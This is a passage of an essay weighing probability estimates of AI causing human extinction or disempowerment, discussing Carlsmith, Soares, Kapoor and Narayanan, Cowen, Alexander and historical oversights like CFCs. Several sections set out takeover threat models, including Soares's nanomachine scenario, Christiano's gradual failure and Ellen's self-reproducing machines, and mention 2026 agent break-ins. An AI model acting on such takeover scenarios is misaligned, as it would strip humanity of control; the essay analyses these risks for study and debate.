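|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barrier | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Worldwide ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of failure at each stage is nine times the strong optimist's, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 6,561. Ranges widen in the same way. Someone who gives each safeguard between a 5% and a 25% chance of working gets a probability of doom between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower end as 24%, which seems to be a slip.)

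Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. If there is at most an 80% chance that a scientific barrier or a ban stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, there is at least a 20% chance that neither does. The risk is then below 5% only if there is at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will save us. They consider that quite a strong opinion, but many people are more confident. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that alignment alone will save us at 91%, which, combined with the 20% figure, would bring the risk under 2%.

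The moderate optimist's 6.25% also depends on the number of safeguards. Giving each one an even chance produces a 25% risk with two safeguards and less than 2% with six, so this starting point is less neutral than it looks. The philosophers ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and a ban that could easily last until 2070 might not last until 4000. They also count humanity as destroyed if people survive but lose the ability to make meaningful choices.

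According to the paper, a reader can turn each of Dung's premises into a survival story by denying it. Lists of safeguards and lists of steps to disaster are therefore more alike than they look. In all the estimates discussed so far, disaster happens only if everything on the list goes badly.

### A wide range at every step

People who multiply single numbers ignore how unsure they are about each one. A writer who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow tried to fix this in *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022). Froolow collected many people's estimates for Carlsmith's steps, then had a computer repeatedly pick an estimate for each step and multiply them. Most results were low but a few were very high, so Froolow's headline figure of 1.6%, which describes a typical result, is well below the mean.

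An invented example shows why the mean can be much higher than a typical result. Suppose someone thinks each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 90%. The mean for each step is 55%, and multiplying the six means gives 2.8%. But if each step's probability is drawn at random from those two values, a typical draw has three steps at 90% and three at 20%, which gives only 0.6%. About 70% of the 2.8% comes from the one draw in nine in which at least five steps are at 90%.

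A person who wants the probability of disaster needs the mean. If nine of ten bridges are sound and the tenth collapses under any car, a driver who crosses one without knowing which is which has a 10% chance of falling, even though the typical bridge is safe. The 1.6% figure instead estimates how large the risk would probably look if somebody settled every uncertain step. It suggests that further research would probably be reassuring, but might show that the danger was much greater than most people had thought.

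The result also depends on how the computer combines the answers. If it picks the figure for each step separately, it will often combine one person's optimism about alignment with another person's pessimism about everything else. But people who give high figures for one step may well give high figures for the others. If so, keeping each person's answers together would produce more very high results and raise the mean. A wide spread of opinion also shows only that people disagree, and the estimates could all be too high or all too low.

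### Starting from disaster

Nate Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy and thought its 5% estimate was much too low. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives Soares's probability for each premise in the shorter, three-premise version of the argument. Soares gave an 85% probability that people can build APS systems by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. He gave 95% to the claim that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, compared with Carlsmith's 35%, and 95% to the claim that the unsafe ones would go on to disempower humanity, compared with Carlsmith's 20%. Multiplying Soares's three probabilities gives 77%.

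Soares's overall estimate is about 17 times Carlsmith's, and very little of the gap comes from disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive. His probability for that premise is only 1.3 times as high, compared with 2.7 times for the difficulty of alignment and almost five times for what would happen after alignment failed.

On that last question, Soares expects some AI to become able to kill everybody at once, for example by designing tiny machines that spread unnoticed into every person's bloodstream. He thinks the main obstacle to making them is the quality of thought required, and that a 90% correct design wouldn't have 90% of the effect, so AI could go quickly from merely useful to able to take over. Carlsmith replied that other inventions improved gradually. The first planes could barely fly, and it took years before one could cross the Atlantic. He also found it harder to tell stories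 of sudden takeover without exotic weapons or unlimited hacking.

Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because he might have fallen for the multiple-stage fallacy himself. He prefers to ask how many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a version of this argument in which any one of three problems is enough to kill everyone by 2070: humanity has less than 20 years to prepare for AGI, the technical side of alignment isn't fairly easy, or the research community doesn't approach alignment seriously and competently enough. If the problems are independent and each has a 50% chance of arising, there is an 87.5% chance of at least one.

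Violet Hour objects that each problem in this argument would be enough by itself only if several other things were also true. For a shortage of time to be enough, humanity would have to be likely to die even if alignment was fairly easy and competent people were working on it. That requires three further assumptions: that competent researchers would fail at a fairly easy problem even with up to 20 years, that AI systems would by default not care at all whether people survived, and that those systems would have ambitions large enough to make them grab power on a huge scale rather than settle for more ordinary activities. A person who gave each assumption a 70% chance would get 34% for this one route to disaster. Violet Hour thinks that unless the argument also gives similar support for the other two problems, it takes for granted that doom is the normal outcome.

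The person Violet Hour was answering had made the opposite complaint, that Carlsmith's method seemed to assume "we're fine by default (why?)". Both complaints are reasonable. Carlsmith's calculation counts any future that departs from its six premises as safe, apart from the percentage point or two he would add for other routes, while the argument with three problems counts any future with even one of them as lost.

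Soares accepts that the things humanity needs to get right are also correlated, because a world competent enough to manage one would be more likely to manage the rest. In the earlier example of a world that is either competent or incompetent, the chance that all three safeguards work is also 36.5%, not 12.5%. Ignoring correlation therefore makes survival look too unlikely in a list of things that must go right, just as it makes disaster look too unlikely in a list of steps towards it. Soares still expects disaster because he thinks the evidence, including governments' response to Covid, shows that our world is not competent.

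### Making the two framings agree

Listing the steps to disaster gives the same estimate as listing the requirements for survival if people fill in all the probabilities consistently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy and an independent 50% chance that governments are careful. One person assumes that disaster requires alignment to be hard and governments to be careless, and gets a 25% chance of disaster. Another assumes that survival requires alignment to be easy and governments to be careful, and gets a 25% chance of survival, or a 75% chance of disaster.

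These two people agree on every probability they have stated. Their estimates differ by 50 points only because the first person assumes that the mixed cases end well and the second assumes that they end badly. In a mixed case, either the problem is hard but governments are careful, or the problem is easy but governments are careless. If both people gave mixed cases a 30% chance of ending in disaster, both would arrive at 40%, whichever list they began with.

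Carlsmith's report includes a version of the argument that lists the ways to escape catastrophe, and it gives the same answer as the original. He assigns a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, 13% that people can but have little reason to, 31% that alignment is less of an obstacle than he feared, 7% that no trillion-dollar failure follows, and 8% that such a failure happens but people contain it. With a small allowance for disempowerment that isn't a catastrophe, these add up to about 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe. Soares's three numbers can be rearranged in the same way and still give humanity a 23% chance. Since the rearrangement doesn't change either result, neither of them can defend his number by saying that the argument is really a list of dangers or a list of requirements.

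Anyone can check their own estimate by writing both lists and seeing whether the two results add up to 100%. If six steps to disaster give a 5% chance of disaster, and five requirements for survival at 60% each give an 8% chance of survival, the missing 87% belongs to futures in which people fail at something they supposedly had to get right, but disaster doesn't follow. For example, governments might never agree, but ordinary training might turn out to be good enough. Or careless companies might release an AI that does terrible damage before people stop it.

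The break-ins of 2026 were a small case of this kind, because the companies failed to contain their agents but the damage was limited. The important question for Carlsmith and Soares is how often failures would still cause only limited damage if the AI were far more capable than the people trying to stop it.

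## The case for refusing to give a number

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about nearly every step of the argument, but both put a probability on each one. Some people think nobody should, because there is no sound basis for the figures.

### Where a probability could come from

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the most detailed case for refusing to give a number in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates, because a state that limits what people may do owes them an explanation, and a number isn't one. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask to see the evidence. They don't object to estimating the risk as an academic exercise, and they accept that one-off events can in principle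 have probabilities.

Forecasters usually get a probability by counting past cases. AI has never caused an extinction, and the reference-class problem means people can't agree on what to count instead.

Researchers can also calculate a probability from a well-tested theory, even for an event that has never happened, such as an asteroid wiping out humanity. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency depends on size, so they can estimate how often much larger ones happen. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's agriculture. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between small AI failures and large ones.

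That leaves forecasters' own judgements, which vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. Participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

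Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even the best record on other questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, a common scoring method. Under the Brier score, another common method, each would need about a trillion.

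Those numbers overstate the problem. They are based on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, only about one in a hundred of which concerns a rare event. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. It is simpler to check whether one person's estimates are too high. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none of them happens, they have good reason to lower their estimates, because correct estimates would give that result only 5% of the time. So people can find out who is good at judging rare events in general. The more serious objection is that they can't find out whether that skill extends to AI extinction. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, a good record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster who announced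 that aliens were coming.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule may also raise the figures, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% for something that then happens. A forecaster who can't decide between 0.01% and 1% should expect the best score from saying about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but fifty times the lower one. This is not really a bias, though, because 0.5% is the mean, which is what a person needs when deciding what to do about a danger.

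Kapoor and Narayanan don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a defensible principle about who must justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. One reader asked whether the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate.

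### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Kapoor and Narayanan mostly distrust the numbers, but Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, also distrusts the arguments behind them. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, posted in March 2023, he observed that nobody at the start of the printing era had any real idea what the press would lead to, from the scientific revolution to the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as quite unlikely, including AI ending humanity.

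Cowen thinks that reasoning at length about AI's future from a blank slate makes people too pessimistic, because destroying is easier than creating, and a story about destruction is easier to tell than an account of how a whole society would adapt and hold together.

This is a good reason to be wary of a convincing story of doom, since it might have sounded just as convincing if it were false. In the AI Impacts survey, the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. The bias Cowen describes could explain the higher estimates, but so could good arguments. If destruction really is easier than creation, that is also partly a reason to worry about a powerful new technology.

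His examples from history show that people can't foresee the details of a technology's effects, but they may still be able to judge what to do. One reader of *AI Doom and David Hume*, an essay that shares much of Cowen's outlook, pointed out that people had good reasons to fight Nazi Germany without knowing what the world would look like a century later.

Cowen isn't consistently agnostic. In the same post he expects that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad", and he concludes that "we should take the plunge". He imagines being asked whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land, and answers that nobody can stay on the ground. He argues that Americans had lived through an unusually long period of safety and slow technological change, which was ending with or without AI, so they might as well get AI's benefits in return, and get them before China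 does. In a 2026 article for The Free Press, Cowen answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

If that is true, it weakens the case for trying to stop AI, however dangerous AI is. But it is itself a confident forecast about technology and politics. It also doesn't settle how fast to develop AI or how much safety work to do first. Cowen does support research on alignment, and has funded some of it.

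### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%, so he too thought humanity would probably survive, but he argued that uncertainty can't be the reason for thinking so. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but few people would conclude it was safe to ignore.

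He had trouble working out Cowen's exact argument, so he tried three interpretations. One was that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so people should assume the risk is very low until they have strong evidence that it is higher. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and Cowen hadn't argued for any particular base rate for AI.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they could have died long ago and left an empty ship. But counting the possibilities doesn't give the probability of extinction, because they aren't equally likely or equally specific. If a hundred possibilities counted equally, extinction would have a 1% chance, and anyone could halve it by inventing another hundred stories about the aliens. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more cases than "the aliens' religion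 requires them to give a gift to one civilisation every 555 galactic years".

The remaining interpretation is that people should treat the probability of a danger as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was "no evidence" the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

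His reply to the second interpretation is the strongest objection to Cowen's argument. Each lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but in many lotteries somebody is sure to. In the same way, each detailed story about how AI takes over could be very unlikely even if a takeover of some kind were probable. Cowen needs a reason to think that bad futures are less likely in total than good ones, and the fact that each specific scenario is unlikely isn't such a reason.

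The label "fallacy" doesn't fit all of Cowen's post, though. His case for going ahead relies mainly on the claim that standing still is impossible, and someone could accept that claim and still put the risk at 33%. Alexander responds to that argument with little more than a joke about how good modern America is at stifling innovation.

### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Alexander ends by arguing that someone asked whether bloxors are greeblic, a question made of nonsense words, should answer 50% because they have no information. Anyone who gives a different figure for AI, he argues, must be relying on some information and should say what it is.

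He defended the rule in 2024 in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagined a process whose possible outcomes fall into two groups, which somebody has arbitrarily named "heads" and "tails" without telling you which is which. He argued that you should give heads a 50% chance, even if you know nothing about the process. This is correct, but only because the names were assigned arbitrarily, which gave the more likely group an even chance of being called heads. "Extinction" and "survival" aren't arbitrary names, so this argument doesn't justify giving each a 50% chance.

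Without that shuffle, the answer depends on how a person divides up the future. Someone who treats "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't kill everyone" as equally likely gets a 50% chance of extinction. Another person might see five possibilities: AI kills everyone, AI rules over the survivors, a few people use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, humanity keeps control of superintelligence, or nobody ever builds it. If each is equally likely, the chance of extinction is 20%, and the chance of disempowerment is 40% because the first two both count. These two people know equally little, and neither list is more natural than the other.

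Applying the 50% rule to several questions at once can also produce absurd results. Someone who gives a 50% chance of extinction by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2100 implies that there is no chance of it happening in between. Splitting the future into periods can lower an estimate as well as raise it. A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* thinks it reasonable to start by assuming that superintelligence won't arrive soon, because each possible decade has only a very small chance of being the one when it arrives.

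A more careful defence of 50% is that it limits how badly a forecaster can score. If the penalty is the square of the error, answering 50% to a yes-or-no question gives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, and any other answer might give a larger one. But on a question with five possible answers, the equally cautious reply is 20% for each, so this defence also depends on how somebody worded the question.

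The hosts of the podcast Increments call the 50% rule "insane" in the notes to *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. The best objection to the rule comes from Alexander, who had already told Cowen that nobody can get a probability by counting scenarios that may not be equally likely. The 50% rule does this with two scenarios instead of a hundred.

Alexander's own estimate depends little on the rule. As he says in the 2024 post, nobody really has zero knowledge about AI. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. By then he put the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%. But without the rule, he can't require people who claim ignorance to start from 50%. They can't start near zero either, because complete ignorance doesn't favour any particular number.

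### Knightian norms

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them, from uncertainty, where they can't. Some communities follow what could be called Knightian norms, under which people shouldn't state a probability without an accepted method for working it out. Forecasters and many AI safety researchers treat a probability as just a clear way to report an opinion, so anyone with an opinion can give one. This difference helps to explain why the two sides find each other so irritating, since the first group thinks the second is reckless and the second thinks the first is evasive.

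After Hubinger gave an estimate of more than 10% in September 2026, Shendruk called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that when a famous researcher gives one, the public has to trust the researcher's reputation because there is no method to trust. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complained that journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from a senior scientist at Anthropic and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

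Both are right about how people hear the number. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", which among forecasters marks a figure as an opinion, but a reader used to weather forecasts and medical statistics could easily miss that. Shendruk also argues that averaging many baseless numbers just produces another baseless number. This is true if everyone's errors lean the same way, since averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. She adds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as scams using faked videos. That may be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

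When Cowen called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", Alexander asked whether that meant 33%, 5% or 1%. Alexander suspected that the phrase let Cowen sound open-minded while telling readers not to worry, without having to check whether any number would justify both.

Alexander's case for numbers is strongest when he treats them as a language. A space agency might say it is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and say the same of the Andromeda galaxy, though reaching Andromeda by then would break known laws of physics. Percentages can express such differences. Like ordinary words, they don't have to show how much evidence lies behind them. Alexander answers "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism, which scientists have studied thoroughly, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied.

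But the listener has to know that the speaker is using the number this way. Geoffrey Hinton tried to meet both standards in a BBC interview that Harford quotes. He said that a 10% chance of doom was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Forecasters would find the caveat unnecessary, and people who follow Knightian norms would wonder why he gave a number.

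### Deciding without a number

People who decline to state a probability still have to act, and others can try to infer their beliefs from what they do. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that Cowen has used this test on the other side, challenging people who worry about AI to make forecasts that investors could use. Yglesias replies that the investment advice they have given him was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. That doesn't show they are insincere, because someone who expects AI to make a great deal of money and then kill everyone should buy AI shares, and has no way to profit from predicting the deaths.

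To illustrate how much a policy choice can reveal, suppose a government has three options and can rate how badly each would turn out on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Loss if AI is easy to control | Loss if AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0 | 100 |
| Better defences against AI failures and attacks | 5 | 55 |
| A long halt to AI development | 40 | 20 |

A government that wants the lowest average loss should choose no restrictions if the chance that AI is hard to control is below 10%, a long halt if it is above 50%, and better defences if it is in between. So a minister who refuses to give a probability but chooses better defences is acting like someone who puts it between 10% and 50%. Two ministers who privately put it at 15% and 45% would choose the same policy without first settling their disagreement. This is the practical strength of Kapoor and Narayanan's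 position that governments should adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Their reader's other question was whether such policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They suggest paying people who find security flaws, protecting hospitals and power grids, and checking orders for synthetic biological material. They expect attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands to gain only a few months, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. But the essay is about people misusing AI, and resilience helps less against permanent disempowerment,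 since people can't recover from losing the power to make decisions.

Some rules for making decisions don't use probabilities. One is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, which in the table is the long halt, with a loss of at most 40. Another is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result any of the policies would have given. This rule favours better defences, with a maximum regret of 35, compared with 40 for the halt and 80 for no restrictions. Neither rule favours having no restrictions, so giving up on probabilities doesn't automatically favour going ahead, and can just as easily favour stopping.

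These rules still depend on likelihood, because somebody has to decide which disasters to include. If a halt might let a more reckless country build superintelligence first, the halt's loss in the last column could also be 100, and the first rule would then favour better defences. Anyone can keep adding disasters until every policy looks terrible. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, presumably because they consider them too unlikely. A government that includes AI in the table but not aliens has already roughly judged how probable each one is.

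Other methods have the same difficulty. A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* recommends Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, but they still have to choose which futures to test. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Vaden Masrani, a co-host of Increments, proposes that people suggest possible actions, criticise them and choose the one that best survives criticism. But how seriously to take the criticism "this might kill everyone" depends on whether the chance is closer to 10% or to one in a trillion.

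People can avoid giving an exact probability but not a rough one. The philosopher Richard Chappell asks for at least that much in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. When other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he often can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it's not negligible. They could say which they mean without giving a percentage.

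A rough judgement of the risk can be enough to act on, even without a figure. In 2026 Gowers agreed to advise a new institute that recruits mathematicians to work on AI safety, because he didn't know how worried to be and thought the stakes were high enough for many people to look into the question.

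## The argument that at least one long-term consequence will be missed

Cowen treats ignorance about the future as a reason to go ahead with AI, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. Nobody has ever foreseen every important effect of a major invention. If advanced AI will have many such effects, and overlooking one of them could cost humanity control of its future, perhaps people should expect to lose it. In steps, the argument is:

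1. Advanced AI will have many large and lasting effects.
2. No planner can foresee all of them.
3. People should therefore expect to miss at least one.
4. One missed effect can be enough to end human control permanently.
5. People should therefore expect to be disempowered.

Nobody seems to have published all five steps of the argument together, so this version is a reconstruction. Several writers defend parts of it, but most stop well before the final step.

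The first three steps are hard to dispute. *A survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI* describes five areas in which AI could change the distant future: scientific progress, conflict and cooperation, power and inequality, the way people form beliefs and solve problems, and the values that guide humanity. Nobody could list every effect in even one of these areas. The problem is the word "can" in the fourth step, because it is true that one missed effect "can" be enough even if only one in a million would be. The conclusion follows only if the effects people miss are likely to include one that would be enough.

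### Writers who come close

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues that AI is likely to change every aspect of life faster and more dramatically than anything has since our species began, and that such change is hard to steer, especially when powerful countries, companies and AI systems have different goals. The essay concludes only that the result could be very bad for people. It deliberately gives no probability, and recommends building a civilisation that can respond sensibly to events nobody predicted.

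Sohl-Dickstein's *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (2023) comes closer to the first three steps. He warns that AI will have many profound side effects "all at once", and that some of the greatest risks are probably ones nobody has thought of. Yet he expects AI to do far more good than harm. He also thinks people will hand over so many decisions that they become "passive passengers" in a society run by AI, but this doesn't support an argument about missed consequences, because he has foreseen it.

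In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", the mathematician John von Neumann accepted a similar premise and drew a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote that most first guesses about the changes then under way were wrong, but that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed able to come through "after varying amounts of trouble" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*).

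Remmelt Ellen goes much further in *The control problem*, a forum post based on the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry. Ellen imagines machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. To stay safe, it would have to keep comparing its effects on the world with its goals and correcting any differences. But its sensors and computers could track only a tiny part of its components' effects on their surroundings. Components whose untracked effects happened to help make more components would spread, as useful mutations do. Making and running computer hardware requires conditions that would kill people, such as extreme heat during manufacturing, so Ellen concludes that the machinery would necessarily make the Earth uninhabitable. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

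People can usually control a complicated system without tracking its every effect. A ship's crew can't predict each wave, but they still reach port by correcting their course. Ellen accepts that control is never complete and that the question is whether the control available exceeds the control required. The post doesn't show that the available control would fall short. One reader of *The control problem* considered the scenario plausible but not inevitable, and gave the example of cows in India, which a more intelligent species could eat but has mostly left alone for religious reasons. Ellen replied that examples from human society don't carry over to machines that evolve. That may be true, but Ellen would still have to prove that no machine could keep to a similar restraint.

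### What the numbers show

Suppose advanced AI has 20 important effects, and people have an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that they foresee all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. They therefore have about an 88% chance of missing at least one, and they miss two on average.

The chance that humanity permanently loses control depends on what share of missed effects would cause that loss. If 5% would, each of the 20 effects has a 0.5% chance of being missed and causing it, and the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. If half would, that chance is about 64%. Someone who is 88% sure that people will miss at least one effect could therefore reasonably put the probability of disempowerment at about 10%, about 64%, or far below either.

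The 88% is also easy to inflate by counting the same effects in smaller pieces, so a high chance of overlooking something is very weak evidence of danger. Suppose a planner divided each of the 20 effects into five smaller ones, and the chance of missing each was still 10%. People would then be practically certain to miss at least one of the 100, but the world would be no more dangerous. If the fatal share fell from 5% to 1% because most of the new items were less important, the chance of a fatal miss would still be about 10%.

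Misses are probably correlated, as failures of safeguards are, because a more competent humanity would foresee more effects. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be good or bad at foresight, and that its chance of missing each effect is 1% if it is good and 19% if it is bad, which still averages 10%.

| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss | 88% | 58% |
| A fatal miss, if 5% of misses are fatal | 10% | 9% |
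| A fatal miss, if half of misses are fatal | 64% | 48% |

Correlation greatly reduces the chance of missing at least one consequence, because it concentrates the misses in worlds where foresight is bad. Its effect on the chance of a fatal miss, one that ends human control, depends on how many misses are fatal. If few are, correlation hardly changes that chance, because even a world with bad foresight would seldom have more than one fatal miss. If half are, correlation lowers it more, because such a world often has several fatal misses when one would be enough to end human control.

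Missed consequences might also be more dangerous together than separately. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the cause will probably be what he calls a "hot mess". In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines job losses turning the public against AI, a terrorist attack leading the US government to restrict the best models to secret work, and China starting its own secret programme, until one side strikes first. None of these events would be fatal alone, so counting only the misses that would be fatal by themselves leaves out part of the risk. Barak still thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

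### From a miss to a permanent loss

An effect that people miss makes them lose control of the future only if it is harmful, the harm would become permanent if nobody dealt with it, and people fail to notice and stop it in time. If half of missed effects are harmful, a fifth of those would become permanent, and people fail to stop half of those in time, then 5% of missed effects lead to a loss of control. The lower of the two estimates above could come from assumptions like these. For half of missed effects to lead to a loss of control, the three probabilities would need to average about 79%.

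Many missed effects are not harmful, and some can be good. The survey of long-term impacts describes both good and bad possibilities in each of its five areas. Even an irreversible loss of control need not be a disaster. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that computer viruses have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. This comparison concerns the loss of control over some AI systems, which is much less than humanity losing control over its future.

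Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good example of a technology with a harmful effect that people missed and later corrected. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed them as refrigerants in the late 1920s, to replace gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them seem very safe but also let them last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. There, sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, more than 40 years after CFCs went on sale. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no one had predicted. Governments agreed two years later to phase the chemicals out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

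People were partly lucky to have so much time. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that the chemical industry might have developed similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. Those compounds could have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

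Leaded petrol, another of Midgley's inventions, is a weaker example because people didn't really miss the danger. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and workers who made the additive died in 1924, a year after it went on sale. A reader of AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives it as a case of companies ignoring warnings, and cites an estimate that Americans born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 IQ points to lead. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The correction came about a century late. The case also shows a danger that the arithmetic leaves out, which is that people can foresee a consequence and let it happen anyway.

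In both cases the harm built up slowly, but the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, left no time for correction. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they thought the lithium-7 that made up much of the fuel would contribute little. They had overlooked a reaction in which fast neutrons split lithium-7 and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and this fed the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

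Castle Bravo is the best historical support for the claim that a single oversight can matter a great deal. But the amount of fuel in the bomb limited the damage, whether or not anyone understood the reaction. An oversight about AI could end human control only if there were no similar limit, or if the limit were too high to prevent this.

In 1942 Edward Teller had raised the possibility of a reaction without such a limit, in which an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and burn up the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others correctly calculated that the burning air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could produce it. Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a 1946 report at Los Alamos, the laboratory that later designed the Castle Bravo bomb. So people can sometimes rule out a catastrophe in advance, at least when somebody has thought of it and the physics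 is simple enough to calculate.

Physicists at one laboratory correctly assessed a danger that someone had raised, but were wrong about a reaction that nobody had thought to question. This supports the claim that people should expect to miss things. It can't show how often such mistakes are fatal, because these cases are famous for being dramatic and we can only study the ones humanity survived.

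### Noticing in time

The chance of correcting a mistake depends on how quickly it does harm compared with how quickly people notice and agree on what to do. After Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty, even though they needed to replace only one family of chemicals. If AI compressed decades of change into a few years, a problem that would otherwise have grown as slowly as the ozone hole might be out of control before a similar treaty was ready.

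AI could also make the harm harder to see. Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that AI will be better at achieving goals people can measure than the goals they care about. Police forces might use it to reduce reported crime rather than actual crime, and companies might use it to raise profits by manipulating customers. People would fix such problems for a while, but the fixes would become too complicated to work out without AI. Many people really would be getting richer, so experts could disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when everyone recognises that things have gone badly wrong.

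Successful corrections could even make people less ready for a larger failure. Christiano writes that if people handle small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take expensive precautions. Eventually people could depend on automated systems so much that they couldn't recover if many of them failed together, and he thinks such a collapse would most likely happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The gradual handover to AI that Growiec and Prettner describe would involve no failure at all, and *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* predicts it in almost every role, even art and companionship.

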